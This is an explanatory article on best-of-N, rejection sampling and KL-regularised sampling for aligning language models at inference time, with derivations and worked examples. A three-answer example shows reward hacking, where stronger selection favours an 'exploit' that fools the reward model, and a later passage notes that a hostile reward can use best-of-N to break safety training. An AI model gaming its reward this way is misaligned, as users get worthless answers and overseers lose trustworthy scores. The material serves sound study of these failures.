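# Best-of-N and rejection sampling for aligning language models at inference time

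## Choosing among sampled answers: the basic ideas

For each prompt (the text a user types in), a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and software produces one reply by drawing at random from that distribution. The same question asked twice can therefore get two different answers, one much better than the other. Best-of-N sampling and related methods take advantage of this variation by drawing several answers, scoring each one, and using the scores to choose which one the user sees. These methods do not change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call this inference-time alignment because all the steering happens during inference, when the model is producing answers.

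The *base model* supplies the candidates. Despite its name, it has usually already been trained to follow instructions. It is also called the reference policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ denotes the probability that it produces answer $y$. The notation omits the prompt because it stays fixed throughout. The *reward model* is a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is supposed to be higher for better answers.

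### Where the scores come from

Most reward models for open-ended tasks come from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, gave it a new output that produces a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The usual statistical assumption behind this, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

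$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\big)}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

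The result, $\hat r$, is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward* $r^\star$, the quality somebody actually wants, which the sampler cannot observe when choosing. Depending on the task, the true reward might be a careful reader's preference or whether a proof is valid. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) relates the two rewards through the probability that an answer is correct given its score. If that probability always rose with the score, the highest-scoring candidate would also be the most likely to be right. Training does not guarantee this, and examples are scarcest among the high scores that selection favours.

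Some of the error is already in the human labels before training begins. On a subset of their comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A model that imitated the labellers perfectly would still inherit those disagreements. The problem remains in mathematics, even though answers there are right or wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct final answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, so checking the final answer is a poor proxy for checking the reasoning.

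*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NVIDIA entered in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Its last stage took up to three finished proofs per problem, collected 48 model-written grades for each, and submitted the proof with the highest average. At the contest deadline, the system's internal verifier estimated its total at roughly 32 points out of 42, and a separate jury of models, run afterwards, produced about the same estimate. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both the verifier and the jury credited proofs that officially earned one point each. Because both made the same mistake, Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a shared blind spot rather than noise, so averaging more grades of the same kind would not have corrected it.

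### Best-of-N

The simplest selection rule, best-of-N, has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ answers independently from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling in 2020 alongside reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights by trial and error to increase its reward. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model to the ordinary answers 58% of the time.

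The rule is still used, often after a filter has removed some of the answers. For the "high compute" coding results in its 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each programming task, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and had an internal scoring model pick the best of the rest. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 77.2% to 82.0%. Anthropic also mentions "additional complexity" in the high-compute set-up, so selection may not account for all of that gain.

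Developers choose selection over retraining mainly because it is much easier to set up. Liu and colleagues describe the standard reinforcement-learning method as computationally demanding because it needs repeated sampling from the changing model, repeated weight updates, and a further learned function to steady the estimates. Best-of-N needs only the ability to draw answers and score them, so a developer who gets a better reward model can use it immediately. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) present selection as a lightweight alternative or complement to reinforcement learning in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*.

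Best-of-N requires more computation at inference time because the model generates $N$ answers to every prompt instead of one. The returns also diminish as $N$ grows. If one answer in ten is excellent, a single draw finds an excellent one 10% of the time, ten draws include at least one 65% of the time, and fifty draws 99.5% of the time, so the last forty draws add less than the first ten. The selector must then pick the excellent answer, and it can only choose among answers the base model produces. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that a larger $N$ improves the final answer only when the candidates differ enough from one another and the selector is reliable.

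### How far selection moves the model

Selecting among sampled answers changes the distribution of answers users receive without changing the model's weights. Comparing selection rules requires a measure of how much each rule changes that distribution.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt with A half the time and B half the time, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. Best-of-two returns A only when both draws are A, which happens a quarter of the time. The new distribution is therefore 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

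The *density ratio* of an answer is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base model. The ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for B and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for A, so best-of-two makes B 1.5 times as likely as under the base model and A half as likely.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses these ratios into one number. Take the logarithm of each ratio and average the results, weighting by the new distribution:

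$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = 0.75\ln 1.5+0.25\ln 0.5\approx 0.131$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, since averaging under the base model instead, with the ratios inverted, gives 0.144. Because KL is an average of logarithms, it can be fairly small even when a few rare answers have very large density ratios. A sampler that always returned B would have a divergence of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, and one that returned an answer the base model never produces would have an infinite divergence.

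### Putting a price on divergence

Both retraining and selection are often judged against the same mathematical goal: a high proxy reward without straying too far from the base model. Written out, the goal is to choose the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The *regularisation strength* $\beta$, a positive number, is the penalty in units of reward for each nat of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty in their reinforcement learning to keep the model from collapsing onto one type of output, and to keep outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

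This problem has an exact solution, and a short derivation finds it. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, and what remains is

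$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best choice. This distribution, called the *KL-regularised target*, is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled.

A large $\beta$ penalizes divergence heavily, so the target stays close to the base model. In the example with answers A and B, the probability of B is 0.525 at $\beta=10$ and rises to 0.99995 at $\beta=0.1$, where the penalty is much weaker. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target keeps only the highest-scoring answers, in the proportions the base model gave them. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, this limit is the base model's distribution over its correct answers.

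The best-of-two distribution from before, 0.25 and 0.75, is the target for $\beta=1/\ln 3\approx 0.91$. With three or more scores, an exact match like this is generally not possible. Doubling every score doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, since only the order of the scores matters, but it changes the target as much as halving $\beta$ would.

Notation varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for the quantity called $\beta$ here. Wang and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse, so a *larger* $\beta$ in their formulas puts more weight on reward.

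### Exact rejection sampling

The formula for the target gives no direct way to draw from it, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Rejection sampling gets round this using only draws from the base model. Let $w(y)$ be the density ratio of the target to the base model, and let $M$ be its largest value over all answers. Then:

1. Draw one answer $y$ from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability $w(y)/M$, and return it if accepted.
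3. Otherwise discard it and start again.

The chance that a given round both draws $y$ and accepts it is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{w(y)}{M}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,M}=\frac{\pi(y)}{M}$$

The base model's probability cancels, so the chance that a given answer is drawn and accepted in a round is its target probability divided by $M$. Since $M$ is the same for every answer, accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly. Summing over all answers gives a probability of $1/M$ that a round ends in acceptance. The rounds are independent, so the expected number of draws until an answer is accepted is $M$.

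For the target that gives B a probability of 0.75, $M$ is 1.5. The sampler always accepts B and accepts A one time in three. A round then yields B with probability 1/2 and A with probability 1/6, which matches the target ratio of three to one. The sampler needs 1.5 draws on average to produce an answer.

With the KL-regularised target, $Z$ appears in both $w(y)$ and $M$, so it cancels in the acceptance probability, which becomes $\exp((\hat r(y)-\hat r_{\max})/\beta)$. Computing this requires the highest score any answer could receive, or an upper bound on it. A bound that is too high wastes draws but keeps the result exact. If the bound is too low, the formula gives some answers acceptance probabilities above one, and the output no longer follows the target. The number of draws needed averages $M$ but has a long tail, so a sampler with a fixed budget can run out of samples before it accepts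 anything.

Filtering by a test is the simplest case. If a fraction $p$ of the base model's programs pass, and the target is the base model restricted to passing programs, then $w$ is $1/p$ for a program that passes and zero for one that fails. The rule accepts every passing program and rejects the rest, which takes an average of $1/p$ draws per accepted program. Anthropic used this kind of filter when it discarded patches that broke visible tests, and then applied best-of-N to the remaining patches.

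Nakano and colleagues, like many others since, used "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N, but the two procedures differ. Best-of-N compares candidates with one another and always returns one after $N$ draws. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects each candidate separately and continues until it accepts one, so the number of draws varies.

### Win rate

Scores from a reward model have no natural unit, so many evaluations use a win rate instead. The *win rate* of a selection rule is the chance that its answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. The base model has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself. In the example with A and B, the probability that best-of-two returns B and the fresh answer is A is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two answers tie with probability 0.5, so the win rate of best-of-two is 0.375 + 0.5/2 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

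A win rate depends on the opponent. The best-of-64 WebGPT model won 68% of comparisons with its own base model, 56% with answers that human demonstrators wrote, and 69% with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Only the first of these is a win rate in the sense used here. Win rates also don't measure how much better an answer is, so a barely better answer counts as much as a vastly better one. They depend on the judge too, so if the reward model decides the winner, all its mistakes affect the win rate.

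### An example with three kinds of answer

In a hypothetical example, most of a base model's answers to a prompt are ordinary, some are good, and one in a hundred is an *exploit*. An exploit is worthless to the reader but gets the top score because it happens to trigger a flaw in the reward model. It might be a confident essay based on sources that do not exist.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
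|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

A single draw from the base model has an expected true reward of 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.522. Its expected proxy reward is 0.01 higher, at 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.532.

This reward model looks excellent on ordinary evidence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by its average squared error on answers drawn from the base model. Here the error is zero for 99% of answers and one for the other 1%, so the average is 0.01. Someone who checked fifty random answers by hand would have a 61% chance of seeing no error.

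But selection favors high scores, and the exploit has the highest score. A sampler that always returned the exploit would have a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of zero. Its win rate would be 99.5% with the reward model as judge and 0.5% with a judge who could see true quality. The density ratio of the exploit would be 100, and the divergence from the base model would be $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats. A sampler that always returned the good answer would have a true reward of 0.8, the highest possible, and a divergence of only 2.4 nats. But the reward model scores the exploit above the good answer, so selecting more strongly for high scores eventually leads to *reward hacking*, in which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

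## The view that best-of-N is nearly the best trade of reward for divergence

Suppose for now that a higher score from the reward model always means a better answer. Selection then has no scoring errors to amplify, and we can judge best-of-N by how much reward it gains for the divergence it causes. Several theorems show that this trade is close to the best any method could achieve. These results count divergence against a method. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small KL divergence is supposed to mean that the new distribution keeps most of the base model's capabilities, including those the reward does not measure.

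### The rank of the returned answer

Give each answer a rank $u$, the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. If no two answers tie and each one has a negligible probability, the rank of a random base-model answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the highest of $N$ such ranks. The highest rank is below $u$ only if all $N$ are, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the returned answer's rank:

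$$N u^{N-1}$$

The base model's density is 1 at every rank, so this is also the density ratio. With $N=4$, the median answer becomes half as likely as under the base model, and the best answer becomes four times as likely. Only answers above rank 0.63 become more likely.

The win rate follows directly. A returned answer of rank $u$ beats a fresh base-model answer with probability $u$, so the win rate is the average rank:

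$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The same result follows without calculus. With the fresh answer and the $N$ candidates pooled, each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(N+1)$.

For the KL divergence, average the logarithm of the density ratio, $\log N+(N-1)\log u$, over the returned answers. Only $\log u$ varies. Since the highest rank is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, the quantity $u^N$ is itself spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages $-1$, so $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, and

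$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 |

Neither formula depends on the prompt, the model or the shape of the reward. Once $N$ is large, each doubling of $N$ adds about 0.7 nats of divergence and roughly halves the chance that a fresh answer beats the selected one.

### When the formula overstates the divergence

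Stiennon and colleagues, among many others, used $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. A language model has a finite set of possible answers, and some of them can have a substantial probability. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a base-model answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower, the exact probability that best-of-N returns $y$ is

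$$F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

If the answers are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a stretch as long as its base probability, then drawing an answer is like picking a uniformly random point and reading off the stretch it lands in. Best-of-N picks $N$ points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The position of that point diverges from uniform by exactly $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The user sees only the answer, which identifies the stretch but not the position inside it. By the data processing inequality, discarding information can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the answer's divergence from the base model is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound by essentially this route and extends it to rewards with ties, which the proof by Beirami and colleagues had excluded.

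Beirami and colleagues' simplest counterexample is the case of A and B from the previous section. For best-of-two, the formula gives 0.193 nats, but the exact divergence is 0.131. As $N$ grows, the formula's value increases without limit, while the true divergence approaches $\log 2\approx 0.693$, the value for always returning B. The win rate approaches 0.75, since half of the fresh answers are also B and tie.

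The three-answer example also falls short of the formulas. The win rates here take the reward model as judge.

| N | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Exact KL | Exact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.666 | 0.149 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.474 | 2.75 | 0.97 |

At $N=4$ the sampler's divergence is only a third of what the formula predicts, because two times in three all four candidates are ordinary and there is no better one to select. These figures would be the same if there were a million different ordinary texts with equal scores, provided the sampler broke ties at random.

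How much this matters depends on the task. Beirami and colleagues showed that if all scores differ and no single answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For 64 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for essays with finely graded scores. It fails for short factual questions, where one answer may have most of the probability, and for pass-or-fail tests, where huge numbers of answers tie. If a tenth of the base model's programs pass, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10\approx 2.3$ nats, however many samples the developer draws.

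Nobody can list every possible text to compute the exact divergence, so Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that uses only the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned answer, which software can read off the model:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\Big(\log N+(N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}$$

The estimate treats the returned answer as the top-scoring one, occupying a stretch of length $\varepsilon$ at the end of the line, and treats everything below that stretch as continuous. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula, and when $N\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For A and B, it gives 0.179 at $N=2$, which is still too high, but by $N=64$ it matches the exact value of 0.693, while the old formula gives 3.17.

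Beirami and colleagues tested the estimate on a few hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google. On questions like "What is the capital of France?" the estimate was considerably more accurate than the formula. They have not proved their conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials support it. A single estimate can also be far off when the top answer is rare, because that answer may or may not appear among the candidates.

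The correction strengthens the case for best-of-N. Many published comparisons plot its win rate or reward against the divergence that the formula gives. Since the formula can only overstate the divergence, the real trade-off is at least as good as those plots show.

### The highest win rate for a given divergence

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate at a fixed KL divergence. They chose win rate over average reward because comparisons between answers reveal only an order of preference.

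Their solution maximises the win rate under a limit on divergence. The win rate of any distribution is the average rank $u$ of its answers, so this is the KL-regularised problem with the rank in place of the reward. The best distribution therefore weights each answer by $e^{cu}$, where a larger constant $c$ permits more divergence. Best-of-N weights each answer by $u^{N-1}$. For large $N$, almost all returned answers come from near the top of the ranking. The two weights have almost the same shape there, since $u^{N-1}$ is close to $e^{-(N-1)(1-u)}$.

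A second comparison shows that the result isn't trivial. Beirami and colleagues analysed rewind-and-repeat, a rule that draws answers until one reaches a fixed score threshold. If a fraction $w$ of base-model answers reach it, the rule has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1-w/2$. The table assumes no ties and sets the threshold so that the rule's divergence equals best-of-N's.

| N | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate | Rewind-and-repeat win rate | Average draws for rewind-and-repeat |
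|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.735 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 0.920 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 0.9846 | 0.9846 | 0.979 | 23.9 |

Best-of-N is within half a percentage point of the optimum at four samples, and the difference soon becomes too small to measure. Rewind-and-repeat does worse because it treats all answers above the threshold alike instead of preferring the best, but it needs fewer than half as many draws. Beirami and colleagues accept that it raises reward more effectively for a given amount of computation, and leave open how to balance reward, divergence and computation.

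Gui and colleagues assume continuous scores, which rules out ties, but best-of-N can still be nearly optimal when answers tie. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 has a win rate of 0.8607, and the highest win rate possible at the same divergence is 0.8615. Beirami and colleagues found a similarly small difference in an example with answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

### A ceiling on average reward

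Mroueh proved a limit on the average reward that any method can gain from a given divergence, and the argument is short. The previous section showed that the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is never more than $\beta\log Z$. Measure scores from the base model's average, and suppose that they are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\log Z$ is at most $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so for every positive $\beta$

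$$\text{gain in average reward}\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which gives

$$\text{gain in average reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A method already at the ceiling thus needs at least four times the divergence to double its gain. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot raise this ceiling. The ceiling is higher when the base model produces more very high-scoring answers, because heavier tails add a term proportional to the divergence itself.

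The inequality gives the maximum possible gain, but best-of-N may not get near it. When the base model's scores follow a normal distribution, the KL-regularised target reaches the maximum exactly. At the divergences of best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, the maximum is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations. Best-of-N gains 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34, which is more than 90% of the maximum each time. With other score distributions, best-of-N can come closer to the maximum or fall further short of it.

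*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under what it calls strong assumptions, that best-of-N approximates the KL-regularised target with a $\beta$ that depends on $N$. To leading order, this $\beta$ is the spread of the scores divided by $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the implied penalty on divergence falls very slowly as the developer adds samples.

### Long answers

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger agreement, between whole distributions, for very long answers. They consider answers of $m$ tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and allow a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, or $m\delta$ in total. The optimum is the distribution with the highest average reward within that allowance, which is a KL-regularised target. They prove that the KL divergence between this optimum and best-of-N with $N=\exp(m\delta)$,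 divided by $m$, goes to zero as the answers get longer.

The proof has three parts:

1. The divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most $\log N=m\delta$, so it stays within the allowance.
2. Among $e^{m\delta}$ random answers, the sampler can expect to see patterns of token frequencies whose probability is around $e^{-m\delta}$ or higher. These are the patterns within $\delta$ nats per token of the base model's own frequencies. The highest-scoring pattern among them is also the typical pattern of the optimum, so best-of-N earns the same reward per token in the limit.
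3. The optimum is unique. Any distribution that stays within the allowance and falls short of the optimal reward by $\epsilon$ has a divergence of at most $\epsilon/\beta$ from it, where $\beta$ is the regularisation strength of the optimum. Nearly equal reward therefore forces the distributions together.

The result assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. No real language model generates text this way, and few useful rewards have this form. The conclusion is also about divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two distributions may keep growing as the answer gets longer, as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length.

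Best-of-N can also require too many samples. Reaching a divergence of 0.05 nats per token takes about 148 samples for a 100-token answer, but about $5\times10^{21}$ for a 1,000-token answer. At that length, a developer who keeps $N$ at 64 gets only 0.004 nats per token. Mroueh bounds the total divergence between best-of-N and the optimum at finite $N$, for scores between $-M$ and $M$. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ but includes a factor of about $e^{2M/\beta}$, which is roughly half a billion for $M=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, so it is too loose to be much use at practical sample sizes.

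Simulations suggest that the agreement often begins much earlier than these proofs guarantee. When Yang and colleagues generated random base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-N and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it was still below 0.5 nats, though that is not negligible. The simulations used artificial distributions rather than language models, but their results did not depend on long answers.

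*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) later removed the least realistic assumption. It uses a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends on the current state, which can contain the last several tokens. A language model with a limited context window is such a chain, though with an enormous number of states. With $N=\exp(m\delta)$ as before, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the optimum again goes to zero.

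The reward in their theorem must still be a sum of local scores, each depending on two neighbouring states. Repetition penalties and some measures of style fit this form. Proof validity does not fit easily, because a single wrong step can invalidate an otherwise correct argument. The number of samples in the theorem is also still exponential.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out when best-of-N exactly matches the KL-regularised target for a single draw with continuous scores. Best-of-N weights an answer by $F(r)^{N-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the fraction of base-model answers that score at most $r$, and the target weights it by $e^{r/\beta}$. The two match only if $F$ rises exponentially to 1 at some maximum score, so that scores are densest just below the maximum and exponentially rarer further down. In a discrete version of this case, with $d$ equally likely answers, the remaining divergence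 shrinks roughly as $1/8d^2$ for large $N$. They leave the question open for arbitrary discrete distributions, which are what real models produce.

### Distance from the base model and harm

All these results treat divergence as the drawback of selection. Some evidence suggests that divergence tracks unwanted changes. Gui and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt on dialogue data from Anthropic, and used answer length as an example of a property that selection should not change. Best-of-8 often beat the base model and changed the average length very little, while several training methods needed much larger changes in length to reach comparable win rates.

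Best-of-N also makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model, because it can return an answer only if the base model produced it in one of $N$ draws. A low average divergence does not guarantee such a limit. If the base model gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, best-of-64 gives them at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model scores them highest.

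But KL divergence measures how far probability has moved, not whether it moved toward better or worse answers. If the exploits in the three-answer example were replaced with excellent answers that had the same probability and score, every number in the table would stay the same. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge the danger, noting that an attacker who supplies a hostile reward can use best-of-N to break a model's safety training, and that the method's efficiency helps explain why this works.

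The larger omission is the reward model's own errors. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, describe the earlier analyses as idealised because they assume that the proxy reward matches the true reward. They drop that assumption and study a softened version of best-of-N, which picks among the candidates at random, favouring high scores. Mroueh does include one result for an imperfect proxy. If its score is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any answer, the upper bound on the gain in true reward rises by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound does not rule out a loss, and in the three-answer example $\varepsilon$ is 1, the full width of the scale. In that example, best-of-64 wins 97% of comparisons with the reward model as judge, but 47% of the answers it returns are exploits.

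## The view that one should sample from the KL-regularised target itself

Some researchers propose sampling from the KL-regularised target itself, rather than using best-of-N to approximate it. In best-of-N, N determines both how much computation the developer uses and how strongly the rule favours high scores. Sampling from the target separates the two, because the developer sets the strength of that preference through β, the weight on the KL penalty, and extra samples only make the output follow the chosen distribution more closely.

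*Sample, Don't Search* objects that as N grows, best-of-N keeps moving away from the base model towards whatever scores highest, which is harmful once the highest scores are wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, add that some tasks call for a varied sample of valid outputs rather than a single best one. They also cite experiments in which sampling worked better than maximisation when the scorer was unreliable.

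### The loss from missing the target

Write $J_\beta(\pi)$ for the regularised objective, the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. The first section showed that it equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, so its maximum is $\beta\log Z$, at $\pi=\pi_\beta$. Subtracting $J_\beta(\pi)$ from this maximum gives the loss of any other distribution:

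$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Maximising the objective is therefore the same problem as sampling accurately from the target. The table shows the identity for the three-answer example at β = 0.2.

| Rule | Proxy reward | KL from base model | Objective | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 | 0.039 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.611 | 0.22 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
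| Best-of-14 | 0.758 | 1.28 | 0.502 | 0.069 |
| Target | 0.628 | 0.28 | 0.571 | 0 |

Best-of-4 is almost optimal here. Best-of-14 is worse than a single ordinary draw because, at this strength of KL regularisation, the penalty for its extra divergence exceeds its extra reward. But every figure in the table uses the proxy reward, so a small loss shows only that a rule samples accurately from the target, and the answers may still be bad.

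### Soft best-of-N

The simplest way to approximate the target is soft best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, analysed:

1. Draw $N$ answers independently from the base model.
2. Give each one the weight $\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$.
3. Return one of them at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. As β approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring candidate approaches one, and the rule approaches best-of-N. When β is very large, all candidates are about equally likely, so the user gets an ordinary base-model answer.

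The probability that soft best-of-N returns $y$ has a closed form:

$$\pi_{N,\beta}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\frac1N\Big(e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}e^{\hat r(Y_i)/\beta}\Big)}\right]$$

Here $Y_1,\dots,Y_{N-1}$ are the other candidates. The target has the same form with $1/Z$ in place of the expectation. Soft best-of-N estimates $Z$ from the candidates, including $y$. A rare answer with a very large weight inflates this estimate, which is in the denominator, so at small $N$ the sampler returns that answer less often than sampling from the target would.

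Verdun and colleagues proved that the sampler approaches the target as $N$ grows. If all scores lie between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{N,\beta})\;\le\;\frac1N\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)$$

The bound is $O(1/N)$, so doubling the number of samples halves it, but the constant grows roughly as $e^{1/\beta}$. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes 28 samples at β = 1, about 3,700 at β = 0.2 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. A sharper version of the bound replaces the constant with the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, this lowers the requirement to about 1,400 samples.

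Verdun and colleagues also state a matching lower bound of order $1/N$, which would make this rate the best possible. The two equally likely answers A and B from the first section, with target probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, are a counterexample. Soft best-of-N returns B with probability 0.694, 0.724 and 0.738 for $N$ = 4, 8 and 16. The corresponding divergences are 0.0077, 0.0017 and 0.0004 nats. Each doubling of $N$ cuts the divergence by more than a factor of four, so the rate is close to $1/N^2$, faster than the lower bound allows. The upper bound still holds, but the expansion that Verdun and colleagues use for their own two-answer example drops a term as large as the ones it keeps.

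Their bound also doesn't directly limit the loss, because it has the target first in the divergence, while the loss identity has the sampler first. They separately guarantee that the sampler's expected proxy reward falls short of the target's by at most a fraction $M/(M+N)$, where $M=e^{1/\beta}/Z-1$.

Developers may also want to know how far soft best-of-N moves from the base model. For scores between 0 and $R$, Aminian and colleagues bound this divergence by

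$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-R/\beta}}$$

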